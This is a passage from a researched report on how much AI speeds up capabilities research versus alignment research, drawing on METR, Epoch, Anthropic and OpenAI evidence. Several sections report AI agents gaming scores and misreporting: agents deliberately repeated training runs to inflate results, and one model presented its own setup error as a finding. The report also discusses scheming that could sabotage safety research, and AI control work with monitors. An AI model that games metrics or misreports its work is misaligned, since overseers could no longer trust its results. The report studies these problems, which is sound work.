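| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
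| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is pretraining algorithms, where progress depends heavily on compute. Compute is the only factor that clearly favors safety research, while task length makes almost no difference.

On average, capabilities areas score 6.45 and safety areas 5.21, a gap of 1.24 points. Feedback quality widens the gap by 1.18 points and compute narrows it by 1.05, so most of it comes from the factors Wehner weighted less: engineering, sabotage, commercial incentives and data. Compute would need a weight of about 5.4, more than twice what he gave it, to make the averages equal.

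Wehner's forecast is rough. He spent about a week on it. He skimmed a sample of papers, read AI-written reports on each area and averaged his own scores with those of three AI models, giving his own more weight. He says the result is sensitive to the weights, which he is very uncertain about. He also left out how easily many researchers can work on a problem in parallel and which steps will still have to wait for people.

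Adding the factors can also mislead, because a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. Alignment theory gets the maximum score for compute, but abundant AI labor may achieve little if nobody can tell a good theory from a bad one. Similarly, good feedback on a pretraining method doesn't help much if there are no chips to test it on.

### Objections to the forecast

One reader objected that Wehner assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. Wehner agreed that this could change with a new kind of model.

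*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides evidence for this objection. Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each try to invent a post-training technique, with 3,000 hours of chip time per model. It compared their results with those of a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. The task had a clear score, so a measurable goal is not enough to make AI good at inventing new methods.

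Both agents also manipulated the score. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make a useless method look better, and records of their work show they knew this would inflate their results. Researchers had to check everything by hand. In capabilities research, people can discover this kind of cheating by running the training again, but repeating an experiment doesn't help a safety researcher whose metric measures the wrong thing.

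Another reader argued that long tasks will slow capabilities research more than alignment research. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, its developers may have to wait a long time to find out whether a new version is better, unless they find a quicker test. They already have one for pretraining, where they can measure how well a model predicts text. Work on efficiency avoids the problem because it keeps the model's abilities the same. But other capabilities research could lose much of its advantage over alignment research in getting fast feedback.

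The most direct test of alignment would be to give an AI system enough power to take over and see whether it did. Nobody can run that test, so alignment researchers already rely on substitutes, many of which take only minutes or hours.

Capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for abilities that matter in AI research. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model handled tasks of at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. This suggests that feedback in capabilities research will get worse, but it gives little reason to think that feedback in alignment research is good. A quick alignment test is useful only if it is also reliable, and a model that behaves well in a ten-minute test may behave differently when it has real power.

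A third suggestion was that AI will speed up some research areas sooner because they benefit from large amounts of mediocre work. Researchers in AI control, for example, can use thousands of examples of an AI hiding malicious code, even if the code would fool only amateurs. A thousand mediocre ideas for pretraining are much less useful. Wehner agreed that such work helps AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities, the two safety areas he already ranked highest.

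Readers also questioned how much the forecast depends on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers and might sabotage safety research. AI systems may not scheme at all. Wehner had already halved this factor's weight because he was unsure whether scheming would be a problem. Removing the factor entirely would reduce capabilities' lead from 1.24 points to 0.94.

### AI on open-ended research

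Tests on real research projects support the distinction between work with a clear goal and work that depends on judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers.

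According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats to their papers. They stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

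Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Members of the research team disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just stuck with their first ideas. More varied runs, like those Papailiopoulos tested, could help with the second problem, but his method needs a score to choose between the runs.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness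 in an agent that has to judge its own progress.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent on average and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks contain mostly tasks that are easy to score, so models with similar benchmark results can still differ on work that is harder to score.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgment. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented this as an important finding about the other models' abilities instead of a mistake in its setup.

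A much larger experiment had a similar result. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. Maier (2026) concludes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents checked results reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory to join, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) adds that the agents still needed human guidance.

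### Whether judgment is a lasting barrier

Anthropic has tested research judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments from sessions where its researchers, using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem such as why a training run kept crashing, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

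Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human choice could have been better, so this result doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also tested 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If both figures apply to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would be better than the researchers' choices most of the time only if more than about two thirds of those choices were of the weaker kind.

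The increase from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With a sample that small, though, some of the increase could be chance.

Anthropic thinks that research taste might be "just another AI capability", which AI will lack for a while and then acquire, as it did the ability to explain jokes. It also allows that more compute and data may not produce the judgment of a great researcher, and that this may require a new kind of model. In its safety evaluation of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the model well below its human researchers and engineers.

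Other evidence suggests that judgment is improving. As described earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn found that leading models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments. The best average in Epoch's work test rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent in November, if the two rounds are comparable. Where experiments eventually show which choice was better, developers can train the next model on those outcomes, so judgment is probably a skill that AI acquires late rather than a lasting barrier.

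AI may be able to speed up capabilities research without good judgment. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* predicts fast progress on measurable goals such as efficiency, but doubts that this alone would lead to explosive progress in AI. Even on that view, capabilities research would speed up in some areas before AI could do much conceptual work on alignment.

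Conceptual alignment research rarely has outcomes that settle who was right, so developers might have to train AI on expert opinion instead. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) tested this approach in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27 percent better than leading models, and agreed with the scientists about as much as human peer reviewers agree with each other.

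Research taste therefore seems at least partly trainable, even without experiments to show which ideas are right. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than about whether it was new. A model trained on alignment researchers' ratings could learn the same preferences and undervalue unfamiliar ideas that the field needs.

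## How much AI has sped up capabilities research

After an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, and that AI was probably a large part of the reason. The investigation is the best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up capabilities research at a leading developer, but outsiders can check only part of it.

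### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no money. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

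Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said this information could help other AI developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. That check could have confirmed or corrected the 6 percent safety share Anthropic reported for one week in July.

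The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On the scale in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

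| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

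All of these figures measure performance on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for AI companies to train their models to do. METR is unsure how closely the figures track ability in the wider world, and Anthropic's models now come close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. The index also has no natural unit, so twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

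### One jump or a faster trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was an unusually large improvement. Anthropic's internal scores for its unreleased models, which METR reviewed, make it hard to argue that this jump was the only change of pace. Including those scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump.

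There may have been both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. The difference matters for predictions because a jump raises capability once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it.

Even a real change in slope could have come from something other than AI assistance. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a later entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, that the speed-up was mainly in OpenAI's models.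 Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when they too began improving about twice as fast. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for this guess, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation. The next year or two should help show which explanation is right, because they predict different trends. OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after its change in 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as the models get better at research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*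 (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

AI still contributes mostly by helping human researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some of the researchers METR interviewed saw early signs that it is beginning to.

### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

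If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because their labor is only one of several inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps that Anthropic's researchers would have to be about ten times faster. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

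1. **From overall progress to software progress.** Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning better algorithms that get more out of each chip. The growth rates of the two add up. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. If they used to supply half of it, doubling the total means going from ½ + ½ to 1½ + ½, which makes software progress three times faster. If they used to supply two thirds, it becomes 2.5 times faster. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
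2. **From software progress to research labor.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function in which labor and experiment compute have equal weights, so labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software. That gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. **From starting the faster pace to sustaining it.** Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. At the old pace, hiring and growth in compute made up for this. At the new pace they no longer do, because the human staff is growing about as quickly as before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold the pace steady. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at around 10.

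A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does ten days of work every day, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold from internal models. These reports only weakly support the estimate, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

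The second step makes the result very sensitive to the size of the speed-up. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and software used to supply half of it, software progress is 1.8 times as fast. Labor then has to rise to only about 3.2 times its earlier level, before any allowance for harder ideas. A smaller software share in the first step also raises the result. In Greenblatt's early-2025 breakdown, software supplied only two fifths of progress, so doubling the total would require software progress to be 3.5 times as fast.

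### How much credit belongs to compute

Cotra's second step assumes that the compute available for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli thinks it probably grew faster, since Anthropic had good reason to give more productive researchers more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that is the compute Anthropic uses to produce its models, not the research compute its staff use to test ideas.

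Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also multiplies its research compute by K, software progress becomes K times faster. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of that speedup and compute for 45 percent. Applying these shares to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to the extra compute.

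The two assumptions lead to very different estimates of how much faster researchers have become. The table shows the estimate under each if software used to supply half of progress, without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. It weights labor and compute equally, as Cotra does.

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Researcher speed-up if research compute kept to its old trend | Researcher speed-up if research compute rose in proportion |
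|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 5 times |

The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made compute more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. In that sense, METR's 80 percent figure can be right even if Tadepalli is right about the compute. Tadepalli's division is more useful for working out what a limit on research compute would achieve, and he argues that his division strengthens the case for such limits.

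The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's quarterly research compute, excluding compute used for final training runs and for serving customers. If research compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If it grew several times faster than its old trend, Cotra's tenfold estimate is probably much too high. It would also help to know whether teams that got no additional chips sped up as much as teams that did.

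The public figures are less specific. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that spending grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If that growth was steady, research compute could have grown faster only by taking a larger share of the total. By the figures given earlier, the share that did not go to paying customers grew only about 1.2-fold between 2025 and the first half of 2026, much less than the tripling that proportional growth would require. But that share also includes free users and final training runs, and research could have taken compute from them.

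Tadepalli also assumes that each additional chip costs the company the same. This probably isn't true for a company that says demand for its compute has exceeded supply, since it has to take the extra chips from customers or training. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that he admits this. By his numbers, AI's share reaches METR's 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. The cost may well rise, but perhaps less steeply than that, so AI's share under his definition is probably between 44 and 80 percent.

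The dispute also affects estimates of how much a shortage of compute will slow research later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress through labor alone, without faster growth in compute, rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. That argument is much weaker if the growth of research compute did accelerate. Davidson still considers compute bottlenecks plausible later. He thinks the assessment is evidence that full automation of AI research will probably come sooner, but leaves open whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

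Safety research may have sped up much more under Cotra's assumption than under Tadepalli's. Suppose AI helps safety researchers as much as capabilities researchers, safety researchers get no extra compute, and labor has a weight of 0.85 in their work, as in the invented example above. Under Cotra's assumption, researchers are nine times faster, so safety research would speed up by a factor of 9^0.85 = 6.5. Under Tadepalli's, they are three times faster and the factor is 3^0.85 = 2.5, not far above the doubling in capabilities. That small lead could easily disappear if AI helps safety researchers somewhat less than capabilities researchers.

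### Anthropic's own indicators

Anthropic has published several measures of how much Claude helps its staff. All of them rose quickly in 2026, but most measure activity or opinion rather than progress.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Demirer and colleagues' software study supports that view, because it found that AI increased lines of code far more than releases.

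Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR nevertheless inferred from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought it very unlikely that AI helped the company as much as it would help to have employees work four times faster at everything, which is one way to read the result.

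People may also report different gains in speed and in value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI at work, the median respondent reported working three times faster, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's code that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes made a certain type of error a thousand times rarer, but without Claude the company would probably not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

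Anthropic used an earlier survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its AI could not yet automate research. In a review of that report, METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

In the test described earlier, where Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model, the results improved about seventeenfold between May 2025 and April 2026. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it covers a task with a fixed goal and an exact score. Anthropic's overall progress only about doubled, so most of what determines the overall pace must lie outside tasks of this kind.

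Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes employees' coding tasks without needing corrections. For the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether each task succeeded. Employees also give better models different work, which could push the rate up or down.

**Research led by AI.** Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overrate work by similar models. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That bias wouldn't necessarily explain the increase, unless newer models also judge more generously. A larger problem is that the estimate measures who led the work, not how much the work contributed.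 Claude could lead a quarter of all projects while people still make the few decisions that matter most, which would fit METR's finding about the most important parts of training.

Anthropic's summary of its own pace also differed between the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

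The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The second condition is harder to judge if Tadepalli is right that AI led the company to use more compute, because the policy treats AI and compute as separate causes.

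### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of measure, one that depends on neither benchmarks nor anyone's opinion. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is a model's average surprise at each new piece of text it has to predict:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier text)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. A lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use this score to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

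overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss corresponds to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the later model's to a choice among about 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, progress should have slowed, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

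The contrast is partly due to slow progress in the earlier period. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.08 from mid-2022 to February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already that large, so there was probably little progress between GPT-4 and 2026. Another LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the later drop came after OpenAI solved problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for about two years. The company could then apply all of its research from that time at once, along with the compute it had accumulated. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this explanation, people did most of the work and AI may have contributed little.

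This explanation fits the shape of the data at least as well as a sudden contribution from AI does. It also fits OpenAI's forecast. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that he does not regard the 2026 improvement as that avalanche. If the loss keeps falling as quickly after the backlog of research and compute is used up, gw's explanation will be harder to defend.

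The loss is also a narrow measure of capability. OpenAI computes it on text from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code of that kind could score better without being more capable in general. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

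This may be one reason why OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break that broader capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered another hypothesis in a research note from December 5. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer, so a model could become much better at predicting text without gaining as much on tests that allow it to reason at length.

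### Secret methods and flat public records

Work inside Anthropic and OpenAI has accelerated, but METR found no clear speed-up in the public optimization records described earlier for small-model training, chess programs or matrix multiplication.

METR's earlier suggestion that companies keep faster training methods private now has more support. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of its algorithmic progress because they might help competitors, which suggests that it has made advances that aren't public. Its staff also work with unreleased models and far more compute than entrants in public contests. OpenAI hesitated to release its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

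The two kinds of record also measure different things. A capability index rises when a company trains a model for longer, collects better data or builds better tasks for reinforcement learning. The public contests hold most of these fixed and reward only a faster method. Anthropic could therefore double its overall pace partly through work that such a contest wouldn't measure.

Secrecy does little to explain why chess programs and matrix multiplication have kept improving at a steady rate. The volunteers who improve Stockfish can use released versions of the same models. If those models made every kind of programming research ten times faster, progress in these areas should have sped up at least somewhat. Either the tenfold estimate is too high, or it applies only to organizations that have restructured their work around AI and still have plenty of new ideas to test.

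Companies could help settle how much AI has sped up capabilities research without revealing their methods. If they published each model's training compute and loss, outsiders could calculate how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same loss, which would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. An auditor could publish the same trend as one number per year, along with how much research compute the company used to achieve it.

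## What automated safety research has achieved

AI agents have done some alignment research faster and more cheaply than people, but only on problems for which people had first defined a score to measure success. The best evidence comes from two 2026 experiments by researchers working with Anthropic. Both used automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments by themselves.

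### A weak model supervising a stronger one

People may soon have to supervise AI systems that do the work better than their supervisors could. Alignment researchers study a small-scale version of this problem by having a small AI model stand in for the human supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly, and the researchers look for a way to train a larger model on those labels without passing on the mistakes.

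Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe an experiment from April 2026 in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents tried to recover as much as possible of the gap between a floor and a ceiling:

share of gap recovered = (trained model's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

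The floor is the small model's own score, and the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the floor is 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that gets the larger model to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

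Each agent worked in an isolated environment without access to the correct labels, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents shared their findings and code with each other. Wen and colleagues let them organize their own work, because a fixed sequence of steps had given worse results in early trials. Starting each agent on a different, loosely described research direction helped, because otherwise the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the larger model on its own predictions.

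Some of the successful methods were unusual. One checks how well each label fits the way the larger model already groups the examples internally, then trains only on the half of the labels that fit best. It recovered 75 percent of the gap.

The scores overstate the agents' advantage over people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their best result may come from luck or from fitting the test.

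The methods worked less reliably on other data and on a larger model. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming data, but a second one failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods, which had recovered 78 percent of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which could be chance. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude and that the method could still work at that scale, but so far the 97 percent result has been shown only on small models.

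### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten known faults of AI models. The agents tried to remove the fault from a small open model by training the model further. The faults include deception (saying something the model knows is false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

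Other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five then repeated the same loop for up to 48 hours:

1. The agent chooses a method and describes it in a short paper, which it cannot change after seeing the result.
2. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that copy a stronger model's behavior or use test data.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
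4. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, rather than the 40 percent an ordinary average would give. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

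Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues then tested the top method on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and models trained with it outperformed the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, the trained models behaved better in Petri, a tool that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behavior. When agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of benchmarks seems to matter.

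These checks are much stronger than those in the April experiment, though most of the models were still far smaller than the ones companies sell.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

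But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, some will score well by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities, so the human baseline for those faults was weak. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labor, not as a direct contest between people and agents. Under this division, people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

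A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents may not have needed the ideas because most of what worked was already in the literature. For example, 98 percent of their methods against sycophancy trained the model on improved versions of its own answers, a variant of a published technique. The agents were good at trying known techniques quickly and cheaply, which many safety problems may need. But these results are little evidence that the agents could find a new approach where the known ones fail.

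### Aligning a stronger model

AI companies mainly want automated researchers to align the next model, which will usually be more capable than the one doing the research. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The early version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models.

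In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model's score on a Petri audit to 65 percent. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scores 72 percent.

This probably overstates how close Sonnet 5's work came to Anthropic's. Sonnet 5 worked toward the same kind of audit that then measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten faults, while Anthropic's training has to prevent many other problems as well. Still, a slightly weaker model did a useful part of the work in under three days, with far less data than developers of open models have typically used.

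### What people still supplied

In both experiments, people chose the problem, judged that it mattered, and built the scoring method. Building the scoring method took a lot of work. Wen and colleagues balanced and filtered their data to remove shortcuts, and Chen and colleagues relied on benchmarks that other researchers had developed. According to Anthropic's account of the April experiment, the agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful part was setting the direction. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from running experiments to designing evaluations.

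AI is not yet good at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers rate research proposals written by Claude, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. They used the clearest preferences to make a test of 92 pairs of proposals, where a model has to pick the better one in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so in 77 percent. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

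The experts also had trouble agreeing, and before discussion their preferences matched only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, their strong preferences matched 68 percent of the time, and the final test kept only pairs with a large difference in ratings. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix, but others were about whether a technique would work. If experts disagree this often about short proposals, it will be hard to train AI to make such choices or to tell when the training has worked.

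### Gaming the score

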